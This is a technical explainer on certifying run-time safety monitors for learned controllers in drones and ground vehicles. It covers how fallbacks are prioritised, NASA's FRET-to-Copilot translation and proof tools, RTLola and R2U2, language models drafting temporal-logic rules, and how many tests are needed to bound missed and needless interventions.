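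Suppose the drone's rules put harm to people before damage to property. If the hillside is bare, a left turn kills nobody and a right turn kills two people, so the drone turns left regardless of property damage. If the hut is there, either turn kills two people, so the drone compares property damage. A left turn does 45 points of damage and a right turn does 50, so the drone turns left again.

If the authority ranks people on the ground strictly above people in the air, the drone turns right even if the hut holds one person and the aircraft holds four. The weights of 103 and 100 express a slight preference, which a strict order can't do. In this case, they put the loss at 148 points for the hut and 450 for the aircraft.

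Censi and colleagues show how much the order matters. They gave a car's planner false detections of two vehicles appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, because that collision would not be the car's fault.

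#### Which is easier to audit

*Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts* (Oxford, 2026) reports on a newer version that three of the original team published in February 2026. They object that a weighted sum treats safety as something a robot can trade for efficiency. They also reject the common division into hard constraints, which the robot must satisfy, and soft ones, which it may violate. If every option breaks a hard constraint, such a system can only report that the problem has no solution. In Iowa State University's announcement, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, one of the three, says the field has lacked "a principled way to justify these decisions".

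Oxford also reports the claim that engineers, regulators and courts could check a ranked decision after an accident. This is convincing for a single decision, because an auditor can find the highest-ranked rule on which the options differed and check that the robot chose the option that did better on that rule. To check a weighted decision, the auditor needs every score and every weight. A ranking is also easier to put into words, since "people before property" states a ranking exactly but only approximates a set of weights.

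The difference between ranking and weighting is smaller for a whole system. Censi and colleagues were using about 15 rules, but estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups. Within a group, where rules have equal rank, their method still lets developers combine them with a weighted sum. Some rules may not be ranked against each other at all, which leaves a car maker free to choose between them. A drone designer would have to settle every such case to meet ASTM's requirement for one selection.

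A strict order is also sensitive to tiny differences in the top-ranked risk. If the monitors estimate 2.01 deaths for one option and 2.00 for the other, the first rule determines the choice and property damage is ignored, even though the estimates are nowhere near that accurate. The designer could round the estimates to whole numbers first, but this would introduce a sudden change at each rounding boundary.

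Weights can work like a ranking if the designer spaces them widely enough. If all the property one flight could destroy totals less than 100 points, property can never outweigh a life. An applicant who prefers weights should prove a bound like this for each pair of categories that the plain-language statement ranks. For terrain and traffic, a short strict order with weights only inside each rank is probably easiest to defend.

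### Who should set the ranking

The totals of 250 and 245 depend on a judgement about whose lives deserve more protection, although they look like measurements. Someone could object that EVAA hides this ethical decision in a table of numbers, where engineers will treat it as a technical setting.

The designers keep this judgement separate from the code. Skoog told Aviation Week that the architecture does not dictate the weights. A regulator, or whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies, would supply them. The rules could also change during a flight. In an example from the interview, a drone crossing open country in Oklahoma adopts local rules on privacy and noise when it reaches Tulsa. Censi and colleagues go further, arguing that engineers should not choose the priorities concerning safety and liability, and that national and global regulations should set them after public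 debate.

Moral hazard is a good reason not to let the operator set the weights. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, by Morris, Maddalon and Miner, applies this idea from economics, in which people take undue risks because others will bear the consequences. An operator who set the weights would gain by scoring the drone and its cargo highly, while people in huts and light aircraft bore the risk.

In a rulebook, a regulator can fix the highest-priority rules and let manufacturers add their own below them. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom, ranking two previously unranked rules or combining rules of equal rank never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. But applying the rules still depends on the manufacturer's measurements. If its map shows an occupied hut as empty, the rule that protects people on the ground has no effect there.

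Keeping the weights separate is better than leaving them inside the code, because it makes the judgement visible. A designer who always gave the traffic monitor priority would also be making an ethical choice, but fewer people would notice. But reviewers don't learn much from the number 103 alone. The authority should also publish the cases whose outcome depends on it, such as weighing the risk to two people in a hut against the risk to two in an aircraft, so that people who know nothing about drones can disagree with the weighting.

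Changing the rules of behavior can change which fallback takes over, so for the certifier those rules are part of the switching condition. A new set of local rules therefore needs its own evidence, even if the software hasn't changed.

### Whether likelihood counts

Risk normally combines how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. As Skoog describes it, the Moral Compass compares only consequences, so a severe but unlikely harm could take priority over a lesser one that is almost certain.

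Suppose the drone will certainly hit the hillside if it turns left, and has a probability *p* of hitting the aircraft if it turns right. With the original weights, the expected cost of turning right is 250*p*. Turning left into the hut costs 245, so it is the better choice only if

250*p* > 245,

which means that *p* must exceed 98 per cent. If the hillside is bare, turning left costs 20, and *p* only has to exceed 8 per cent. A selector that ignores likelihood turns left in both cases, whatever *p* is.

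One reply is that monitors request control only when a collision is imminent, so every harm that reaches the Moral Compass is already likely. This argument holds for terrain, which does not move, but is weaker for traffic, because the other pilot may see the drone and turn away. NASA's description of the Moral Compass as "weighing the odds of safety" and ASTM's example of choosing the lowest-risk outcome both suggest that the calculation may include likelihood. A strict priority order also ignores likelihood unless its rules measure expected harm.

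Exact probabilities would be hard to justify because each monitor would have to estimate them in a fraction of a second, and the estimates would have to be comparable across monitors. The designer could instead use a few bands, such as up to 10 per cent, up to 50 per cent and above 50 per cent, and multiply each consequence by the top of its band. If the chance of hitting the aircraft is 30 per cent, the traffic monitor's score becomes 125. The drone then turns left if the hillside is bare and right if the hut is there, and both choices are correct. At 60 per cent the score returns to 250 and the drone turns left into the hut, although the exact probability would give turning right a score of only 150. Narrower bands would make such errors rarer, but each extra band needs evidence that the monitors can distinguish it from the next.

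## Making the readable rule and the running code agree

After the applicant and the certifier agree on the wording of a switching condition, a programmer who translates it into software by hand may write something slightly different. NASA's open-source tools automate most of this translation. An engineer writes a rule in restricted English in the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which converts it into a formula in temporal logic. A second tool, Ogma, converts the formula into a program for Copilot, NASA's language for monitors. Copilot then generates code in C, a common language for embedded computers.

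### One rule from sentence to code

*Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a rule against stalling, the sudden loss of lift that can occur when an aircraft flies too slowly. If the airspeed falls below 100 metres per second in flight, the autopilot must bring it back to at least 100 within 10 seconds. The rule has six parts when written in FRETish, FRET's restricted English.

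| Part | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in flight mode | Limits the rule to flight |
| Condition | if airspeed < 100 | Starts the clock when this becomes true |
| Component | the aircraft | Names what must comply |
| Keyword | shall | Makes the rule binding |
| Timing | within 10 seconds | Sets the deadline |
| Response | satisfy (airspeed >= 100) | States what must happen |

FRET translates this into a formula about the past, because a monitor in flight can't look ahead. The formula uses four operators:

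- Y *p* ("yesterday"): *p* was true at the previous step.
- O *p* ("once"): *p* is true now or was true at some earlier step. A subscript limits how far back to look.
- H *p* ("historically"): *p* has been true at every step so far.
- *p* S *q* ("since"): *q* was true at some step, and *p* has been true ever since.

Without one redundant term, the core of the formula is

O<sub>=10</sub> *t* → O<sub>≤9</sub> (*f* ∨ *r*).

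Here *t* means the airspeed has just dropped below 100, or a flight has just begun with the airspeed below 100. The letter *f* marks the first step of a flight, *r* means the airspeed is at least 100, → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". So if the clock started exactly ten steps ago, the airspeed must have reached 100 at least once since then, unless a new flight has begun. The full formula contains four copies of this core, plus terms that mark the start and end of each flight.

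The C code makes this check one step at a time. The aircraft's other software writes the latest sensor values into shared variables and calls a function named "step". If the formula is false, that function calls a handler, which the user has to write. In a run-time assurance system, the handler would select the fallback.

A reader of the sentence could easily miss two details that the formula shows. The airspeed has to reach 100 only once within the deadline, so an aircraft could spend ten seconds out of every eleven below the limit without breaking the rule. The formula also measures the deadline in steps, not seconds. If the other software calls the monitor ten times a second, the deadline shrinks to one second.

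The whole formula begins with H, so once the aircraft breaks the rule, the formula stays false. In Perez and colleagues' flight simulator test, the monitor came on after ten seconds of low airspeed and stayed on after the aircraft had recovered. A designer would therefore need a separate rule for returning control to the learned controller.

This monitor would also call a fallback too late, because it acts only after the aircraft has missed the deadline. The FRETish rule should therefore state the trigger threshold. For the baggage vehicle in the earlier sections, the response could be

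satisfy (distance > 3.5 \* speed & distance > 3.5),

with the timing "always". This is the 3.5-second category almost word for word, and the monitor calls the handler at the first step where it fails. A well-chosen category can thus reach the code with very little loss.

### The ICAROUS drone project

ICAROUS is NASA software that helps drones avoid obstacles and other aircraft when they fly beyond their operators' sight. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to add monitors to ICAROUS using the same tools. The paper presents the work as in progress and reports no flight results. In its example, a drone must stay at least 250 feet from another aircraft horizontally or 50 feet from it vertically. If it meets neither limit, the monitor alerts the operator.

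The FRETish response is "horizontal_intruder_distance > 250 | vertical_intruder_distance > 50", where the bar means "or". The English rule allows the drone to be exactly 250 feet away and the formula does not, but this only makes the alert slightly early. A more important discrepancy is that elsewhere in the paper, Dutle and colleagues describe the same setting with "and" instead of "or". With "and", an aircraft passing 1,000 feet directly overhead would break the rule, because its horizontal distance is zero.

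The formula also covers only one other aircraft. Suppose one aircraft is 100 feet away horizontally but 1,000 feet above the drone, and another is 200 feet away at the drone's height. If the other software reports only the horizontally nearest aircraft, the monitor detects no violation, although the second aircraft is too close.

FRET can't detect this mistake because its variable names are arbitrary until someone connects them to real signals. Dutle and colleagues planned to list the signals available in ICAROUS and restrict FRET to those. They also planned templates that would let an operator fill in the distances for each mission. The tools would then enforce whatever distances the operator chose, but someone would still have to decide whether 250 feet is too close.

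### What NASA has proved and what it has tested

The strongest evidence covers the step from Copilot to C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which produces a new proof for each monitor. It first proves that the Copilot program and the C code start in matching states. It then proves that if their states match at one step, both call the same handlers with the same values and their states match at the next step, whatever the inputs. Together these results cover a flight of any length.

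The tool found several bugs in Copilot, which its developers have fixed. In one, Copilot defined the sign of zero as 0, but the generated code gave 1. A monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed could have mistaken level flight for a climb.

For decimal arithmetic, the proof shows that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, but not that rounding errors are small enough. CopilotVerifier examines the code with compiler optimisation turned off, so developers who turn optimisation on for the version that flies have to trust that the compiler preserves the code's behaviour.

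| Link | Evidence | What the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to FRETish | Human review, with FRET's diagrams and simulator | The choice of words, numbers and signals |
| FRETish to logic | Extensive testing | Cases outside the tests |
| Logic to Copilot | Ogma converts the formula piece by piece | Ogma |
| Copilot to C | A proof for each monitor | The proof tool and its models of both languages |
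| C to machine code | Wide use of the compiler | The compiler and its settings |
| Connection to the aircraft | Evidence from the applicant | Sensor values, units, timing and the handler |

In 2020, Dutle and colleagues were defining FRETish in the theorem prover PVS to prove that FRET always translates its sentences into matching formulas. Until then, they relied on systematic tests of event sequences up to a fixed length. Two years later, Perez and colleagues still described the translation as extensively tested.

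Scott and colleagues also used CopilotVerifier on a monitor that checks whether a drone is "well clear" of other aircraft. The monitor defines the vague word "near" exactly. The drone is too near horizontally if it is within a set distance of another aircraft now, or will pass within that distance in less than a set time. A similar rule covers height, and the monitor acts only if the drone breaks both rules. CopilotVerifier solved the main proof goal in under a second. But the four thresholds enter the program from outside, like sensor readings, so the proof holds for any values, and an auditor has to check separately which numbers the drone loads.

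NASA's Langley Research Center has flown Copilot monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify the flights, the team supplied a CopilotVerifier proof and used randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash and that their time and memory use stayed within bounds.

Scott and colleagues ultimately want evidence that convinces human auditors. CopilotVerifier can list each proof goal with a plain description, and an applicant can arrange these in a diagram linking them to the main claim. The team still plans to work with auditors on the format.

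### RTLola and R2U2

RTLola, a monitoring language from Germany, treats sensor readings as streams of values that arrive at different times. A rule can refer to real time directly, for example by counting the GPS updates in the last 3 seconds and warning if there are fewer than 10. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) presents rules for an unmanned helicopter at the German Aerospace Center. Engineers can read the simpler rules without much training, but the rule for crossing one side of a geofence takes about 40 lines of geometry.

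RTLola calculates before the flight how much memory a monitor will need. The team put its monitors on a configurable chip, separate from the flight computer, so that the monitors could not slow down the flight software. Each of the three rule sets needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2 watts. The monitor found all 12 geofence crossings in recorded flight data.

A later project used RTLola in test flights at Volocopter, a maker of electric aircraft. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) found that the rules stayed stable during development while the connections to the aircraft kept changing. They therefore kept the two separate, so that engineers could adapt the connections without changing a rule they had already tested. This also helps certification, since a reviewer would not have to reread every rule when a data format changed.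 In the final flight, the monitor sent its findings to the remote pilot and did not take control.

Copilot generates a new program for each set of rules, but R2U2, from Iowa State University, is a fixed program that reads the rules as data. Its developers can therefore verify it once, although someone still has to check that each rule is right.

*Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification* (Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier, 2022) shows how hard-to-read rules were made clearer, using the example of a rule that exactly one task may use a shared resource at a time. The old version listed every permitted combination of a0, a1, a2 and a3, and reported results such as "2:3 T". The new one uses names and the phrase "exactly-one-of", and reports results such as "RVALID:3 FALSE". It also reports "INACTIVE" when no task is using the resource, so a reader can tell whether the system obeyed the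 rule or the rule did not apply.

NASA's Lunar Gateway project, which was developing software for a space station near the Moon, chose R2U2 after surveying the available tools. *R2U2* (Rozier, 2024) also lists drones, a sounding rocket and the humanoid robot Robonaut2 among the systems that have carried the tool.

R2U2 also shows why testing the monitor is not enough. In 2022, its tests executed 98.1 per cent of the program's lines, and another set compared its output with that of a simpler program on over 2,000 combinations of rules and inputs. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier later wrote proofs by hand for the operators and found errors that had survived in earlier versions. For example, a storage queue with one slot always appeared empty, but two extra slots in every queue had masked the error. The team rewrote R2U2 in Rust,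 a language that prevents many memory errors, and used a verification tool to check the code for 25 operators.

### Errors that a correct translation preserves

Suppose the airspeed sensor in the stall example reports knots, but the rule's threshold of 100 is in metres per second. An aircraft flying at 60 metres per second is far too slow, but the monitor receives a reading of 117 and does not trigger until the aircraft slows to about 51 metres per second. CopilotVerifier would still succeed, because the Copilot program and the C code compare the same two numbers. The RTLola geofence rules reduce this risk by naming their input "lat_in_degree" and showing the conversion to radians on its own line, where a reviewer can check it.

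"Until" has a stricter meaning in standard temporal logic than in ordinary English. Suppose a rule requires the fallback to keep control of the baggage vehicle until the vehicle is 10 metres beyond its trigger distance. In temporal logic, the rule also requires the vehicle to get there eventually, whereas in ordinary English the fallback may keep control forever. If the parked aircraft never moved, the vehicle that stopped 7.4 metres from it in an earlier section would break the rule under the temporal logic reading but not under the ordinary English one.

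"Since" has a similar problem. Suppose a rule requires a vehicle to have been braking since an alarm that sounded 5 to 10 seconds ago. The logic that R2U2 formerly used for past events requires the braking to continue up to the present, but its current logic requires it to continue only until 5 seconds ago. A vehicle that released its brakes 4 seconds ago would fail the old check and could pass the new one.

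A monitor can fail to warn when data are missing. An RTLola example from the Volocopter project warns if the average altitude over the last minute exceeds 300, and uses zero if there are no readings. If the altimeter fails at an altitude of 400, the average drops to zero after a minute and the warning stops. A Copilot monitor can fail in a similar way, because the shared variable it reads keeps its last value until other software replaces it. If a sensor measuring the distance to a vehicle froze at 80 metres, the vehicle would appear to stay 80 metres away. The remedy is a second rule, like the GPS rule on the German helicopter, that calls the fallback when too few readings arrive.

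### Language models as drafters

Writing formal rules takes scarce expertise, so researchers have tried giving the work to large language models. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a test on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o, by then an older model, translated only 49 of them correctly when given no examples to follow. In one error, it treated "unless" as a simple "not", although the requirement meant that a calculation should continue until a condition occurred.

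Newer models did better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software projects, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The models were right on the first attempt in 63 to 83 per cent of cases. Stronger models released since then probably make fewer mistakes. But even at 83 per cent, a set of ten rules would be entirely correct only about 16 per cent of the time if errors were independent.

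The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened 32 times. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system broke the rule. Short requirements could also be hard. One allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and the models got it right only 17 per cent of the time. They often wrote that the override is allowed if neither condition holds, which doesn't forbid it when one does.

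The same mistake would be dangerous in a switching condition. Suppose the learned controller may fly only while the fallback is available. The correct formula is

learned controller flying → fallback available.

If a model reverses the formula's implication arrow, the formula is still true when the fallback fails to take over and the learned controller keeps flying, so the monitor doesn't raise an alarm for the failure it is meant to catch.

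Newcomb and Ochoa recommend checking every "if … then" by hand and suggest that engineers define the basic conditions before a model writes the formula. They also asked each model to explain its formula in plain language, which can help a reviewer who doesn't know the notation. But a fluent explanation of a wrong formula could mislead that reviewer.

It is safer to have the model write FRETish and let FRET produce the logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that this approach was significantly more accurate than direct translation in one of its authors' projects. The reviewer also gets a sentence to check instead of a formula. Zheng and colleagues would treat any specification from a model as a draft and check it for consistent data types, contradictions, links to the system's requirements and agreement with how the system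 behaves.

### Tracing in both directions

Brat and Pai recommend tracing each requirement forward to the monitor's code, which confirms that every rule was implemented. Tracing the code back to the requirements then reveals any behavior that no rule calls for, such as an undocumented exception that keeps the fallback from acting during landing. Brat and Pai also want the trace to start with the system's safety analysis, so that an auditor can see which hazard each rule addresses.

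Automatic translation makes much of this easier. In the stall example, the C handler's name contains the rule's name, "AvoidStall", so an auditor can search from the rule to the code or from the code to the rule. FRET also stores the original English beside the FRETish version and has room for the reasons behind it. Engineers can link a detailed requirement to a more general one, but *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, points out that FRET doesn't define what such a link means. The detailed rule might implement all of the general one or only part of it, and someone has to write down which.

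The published stall example contains the kinds of mismatch an auditor might find. The English rule is about the autopilot, but the FRETish version is about the aircraft. The airspeed is a double-precision number in the Copilot program and a single-precision one in the C header. "Flight" means an altitude above zero in FRET, but in the header it is a separate input that other software must supply. These are probably simplifications for print, but in a real aircraft a mismatch in precision could give the monitor the wrong airspeed. And if altitude means height above sea level, an aircraft parked at a mountain airport would count as flying.

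The trace is weakest at the two ends of the generated code, where people write the sensor connections and the handler that selects the fallback by hand. An applicant should give these parts their own requirements and tests. If the handler selects the wrong controller, the fallback will not take over, even if every proof about the monitor is correct.

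## Testing for missed and needless interventions

Even when the code matches the agreed rule, the rule may perform badly in operation. Sensor readings are noisy, the fallback may respond late, and a learned controller can become unsafe in ways that nobody listed. Testers look for two kinds of error. In a missed intervention, the vehicle needed the fallback and did not get it in time. In a needless intervention, the fallback took over although the learned controller would have kept the vehicle safe.

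Engineers often call missed interventions false negatives and needless ones false positives, but the labels are easy to mix up. Nesti and colleagues use "false positive" both for an unsafe state that the monitor accepts as safe and for an unnecessary stop. A certifier who reads a "false positive rate" should ask which of the two the developers counted.

### Why reducing one error tends to raise the other

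At 15 metres per second, the baggage vehicle from the earlier sections needs the fallback by the time it is 50.4 metres from the parked aircraft. Suppose the learned controller, when working properly, starts to brake at 53.4 metres, and errors in the measured distance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre instead of staying within a fixed limit. The table gives the chance of each error for a single reading.

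| Trigger distance | Missed at 50.4 m | Needless at 53.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 51.4 m | 16% | 2.3% |
| 52.4 m | 2.3% | 16% |
| 53.4 m | 0.13% | 50% |
| 54.4 m | 0.003% | 84% |

Moving the threshold makes one error less likely but the other more likely. A more precise sensor can reduce both. If the standard deviation of its measurement error were half a metre and the monitor triggered at 51.9 metres, each error would have a 0.13 per cent chance of occurring.

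The right balance between missed and needless interventions depends on who is in control. Auto GCAS can prioritize not disturbing the pilot, but a fallback behind a learned controller often has no pilot to rely on, so its designer will usually have to accept more needless interventions.

### Deciding which interventions were needed

A test log shows when the fallback took over, but not what would have happened otherwise. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how to find this out in simulation by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The intervention was needed if the vehicle crashes only without the monitor, and any intervention was needless if the vehicle stays safe both times.

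*RESCUE* (2026), a method for evaluating monitors on robots with learned controllers, adds that an alarm is useful only if an effective response is still possible and acting is better than carrying on, given how common failures are and how bad each outcome would be. The same monitor can therefore do well with one fallback and badly with another. The experiments, all in simulation, compared a single scripted recovery with carrying on. All 262 failures were timeouts, so the results provide little evidence about collisions.

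*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, 2022) proposes three measures. Safety Gain is the harm that the monitor prevents, Residual Hazard is the harm that remains, and Availability Cost is the useful work lost to the monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies them to an image network for landing aircraft. Without a monitor, about 20 per cent of the images led to errors. Several monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. That is a lot of useful work to lose when the system would still make errors on roughly one image in ten.

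### How many tests a target requires

Suppose a learned controller creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the authority accepts at most one accident in 10 million hours. Each dangerous situation is a "demand" on the protection, meaning the monitor, the switch and the fallback together. The protection may fail on at most

(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 10,000

demands. Missed interventions, late ones and failures of the fallback itself all count towards this limit.

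If the protection failed on exactly 1 in 10,000 demands, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure would be

(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 30,000, so an applicant who relies on testing alone needs that many successes and no failures to claim the target with 95 per cent confidence. A single failure raises the required number of tests to about 47,400.

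Waiting for the controller to produce 30,000 demands would take 30 million hours, as long as demonstrating the accident rate directly. Testers save time only by deliberately creating dangerous situations. At three minutes per simulated run, 30,000 runs take 1,500 hours, or about nine weeks on one simulator.

The test situations must resemble the ones that the controller would produce, in kind and in proportion. Repeating one scenario 30,000 times does not give 30,000 independent demands. Retraining may also change the situations the controller produces, so after each update the developer has to check that the old tests still represent them.

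Accidents caused by needless interventions also count towards the accident target. If the fallback stops the vehicle needlessly once every 100 hours, and one such stop in 100,000 causes an accident, these stops alone cause one accident every 10 million hours. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes a model by Kaczmarek that combines a monitor's measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and delays into a bound on the risk of failure over a set period.

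### When the same cause blinds the monitor

Suppose that in 1 per cent of the dangerous situations, whatever misled the learned controller also blinds the monitor. The accident rate is then at least

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 hours,

a hundred times the target, even if the monitor and the fallback work perfectly the rest of the time. To meet the target, shared causes would have to account for no more than 1 in 10,000 dangerous situations.

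A large test can miss this problem. If testers send bad commands to the vehicle while every sensor works normally, all 30,000 tests may succeed because none includes the shared cause. If testers could instead draw situations at random from real operation, 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one shared failure. Separate sensors and different designs make shared failures rarer, but testers still have to expose the learned controller and the monitor to the same disturbance, such as low sun, to find out how often both fail.

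### Taxiing tests at Collins Aerospace and NASA

The Collins taxiing demonstration used a badly trained network to create situations that required intervention. Besides the afternoon test described earlier, Cofer reports one in which a network trained only on afternoon images steered the aircraft at noon. The system predicted how far the aircraft would stray from the centreline and commanded it to slow down or stop when the predicted deviation was too large.

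Cofer gives no counts of missed or needless interventions. A spoiled network is also a fairly easy test because it is wrong much of the time. A well-trained network's rare errors may be briefer and harder to detect.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration in which the system chose between collision-avoidance plans from a neural network and from a backup planner. The tests included various encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and, again, a deliberately defective network. Cofer also reports that a verification program found an error in a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Errors like this make better test cases than a deliberately defective network does, because they occurred in a controller that its developers had trained to work correctly.

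*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a more detailed NASA study of a similar taxiing system. The researchers ran the system in a flight simulator, with a camera on the right wing and a conventional program that steered using the network's estimates. A run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet from the centreline. Because each run took about three minutes, they used a statistical model to choose the next test. The model predicted the outcome for untried starting positions and headings, and testing concentrated on those near the boundary between success and failure.

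The success rate was satisfactory in the morning and higher around noon, but after 2 pm the system practically stopped working. The network had been trained on images taken at 9 am, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow on the runway interfered with it. To address this, He and Schumann added a rule that permits operation only between 9 am and 2.30 pm. A certifier should ask about the last half hour of that window, when performance has already begun to fall.

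The tests also included injected faults such as fog on the lens, images that were too dark or too bright, and a patch of dirt placed at different points in the picture. One network performed very well with dirt in most places but failed when it was in a few critical ones. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when dirt appears in a critical place, and calls the verified fallback only if neither network is adequate. A certifier should not count a switch between two unverified networks as a successful rescue unless the fallback could still have taken over afterwards.

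Most of the monitor's rules allow short lapses to avoid too many false alarms. For example, an aircraft near the right edge of the runway may point further right for up to 10 seconds. If it is taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 5 degrees off course, it moves about 4.4 metres sideways in that time. The rule is safe only if "near the edge" begins far enough inside the runway to leave room for both this movement and the recovery.

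In a shorter 2023 version of the paper, He and Schumann give a similar rule for changing networks. The image must stay blurred for 10 seconds, and the new network must have been inactive for the previous 20. These delays prevent rapid switching but leave a poorly performing network in control for longer. The studies measure how well the taxiing system performs, not how often its monitor misses a needed intervention or triggers a needless one.

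### Comparing switching rules and their timing

*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) presents software that compares switching rules on the same simulated tasks. The software records the distance from danger, the time to a collision if nobody changes course, the share of time each controller is in charge, the number of switches and the time the rule takes to decide. The paper tests two kinds of rule described earlier, one that predicts a single path and one that uses reachability analysis.

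Their published comparison covers computing time, not error rates. The table gives the average time per decision in milliseconds.

| Simulated task | Single path | Reachability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, one vehicle | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| Following a leader past a building, one aircraft | 5 | 37 |
| The same, three aircraft | 12 | 59 |
| The same, ten aircraft | 50 | 114 |
| Avoiding the ground, one aircraft | 6 | 48 |

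Each simulation step represented 50 milliseconds, but with three or more aircraft, reachability analysis took longer than that on average. A simulator can pause until the analysis finishes, but a real aircraft keeps moving, and at 100 metres per second it travels 11 metres in 114 milliseconds. A more thorough rule can therefore miss an intervention that a quicker one would make in time.

The share of time under each controller is also hard to interpret. If the fallback is in charge for 20 per cent of a run, all of its interventions may have been necessary, or the monitor may have been too cautious. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting delay, false alarms, safety margins, task success and successful recoveries. Replaying the runs without the monitor as well would show which interventions were needless.

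Nesti and colleagues measured timing on real hardware, where their pendulum controller has to issue a command every 4 milliseconds. The longest delay in 10,000 measurements was 3.976 milliseconds, including the network's calculation and communication in both directions. That met the deadline by only 24 microseconds, and a longer test might well have included a missed deadline. The monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh, so late output can trigger the fallback even when the pendulum is in no danger.

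### Boundary tests and injected faults

The monitor combines the pendulum's angles and speeds into an instability index, which is near 0 when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the estimated safety envelope. The fallback takes over at 1 and returns control at 0.1. To look for missed interventions, Nesti and colleagues sampled states along the edge in simulation and checked whether the fallback could recover from them. They repeated this with the pendulum's modelled properties varied by 5 per cent and found no state from which the fallback failed to recover.

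The team takes this as confirmation that the estimated envelope is much smaller than the real one, though it acknowledges that sampling can't guarantee this. The small envelope probably causes needless interventions, but it also compensates for a safeguard the team left out. The monitor does not predict one step ahead, so a bad command could carry the pendulum past the edge before the monitor's next check. This never happened in the team's experiments.

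Tests near a boundary find mistakes efficiently, but they don't give a failure rate for operation, because a vehicle in service spends much less time there. An applicant should keep these tests separate from the 30,000 representative demands.

The second system was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. As it nears an obstacle, the safety layer limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. The team tested this in three ways:

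- They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the top speed of about 3 metres per second and aimed the rover at a wall. It stopped without hitting it.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved and came close to the walls, but the speed limits took effect and it finished the course without a safety stop.

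The team kept the side zones small as a compromise, because larger zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only 2 metres wide. They justify this by the network's design, which limits its commands to 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that limit, so the justification no longer applied, although the rover still avoided the walls on the reported run. To keep the zones small, a developer should enforce the speed limit in the trusted part of the system, so that the zones' safety does not depend on the network.

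Software faults are easier to count than physical ones. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Neogi, Young and Dill) describes NASA software that makes a small drone hover, land or return to base when something goes wrong. The team identified more than 90,000 possible test cases, of which 472 were relevant failures. After removing duplicates, they ran all 92 that remained, fixed the errors they found and ran the tests again. The tests cover the identified failures well, but they can't show how often each failure will happen or whether the list is complete.

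### Monitors that are themselves learned

Some conditions that mislead a network are hard to describe in a rule, so developers also train monitors to detect unfamiliar input. One common type compresses each image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. According to *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, the reconstruction should have a fairly small error for a familiar image and probably a larger one for an unfamiliar image. The monitor raises an alarm when the error is too large.

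Cima and colleagues stress that such a detector is a statistical test and can't give a definite yes or no. It has two error rates, one for rejecting familiar images and one for accepting unfamiliar ones. Even when both rates are low, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. Of 100,000 images, it would flag 99 unfamiliar ones and 999 familiar ones, so about 91 per cent of its alarms would be false.

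The designer could require three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms on familiar images from one in 100 to one in a million, and the chance of missing a run of three unfamiliar images would rise from 1 to 3 per cent. But successive images from a camera are nearly the same, and Cima and colleagues point out that where training data were scarce, an error on one image makes an error on the next more likely. The real reduction in false alarms may therefore be much smaller.

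A network's own confidence is no easier to use. The network should be wrong on about 30 per cent of the images where its confidence is 70 per cent, but modern networks' error rates often don't match their confidence. Developers can adjust the confidence figures after training, but they have to check the adjusted figures on new data before using them in the monitor.

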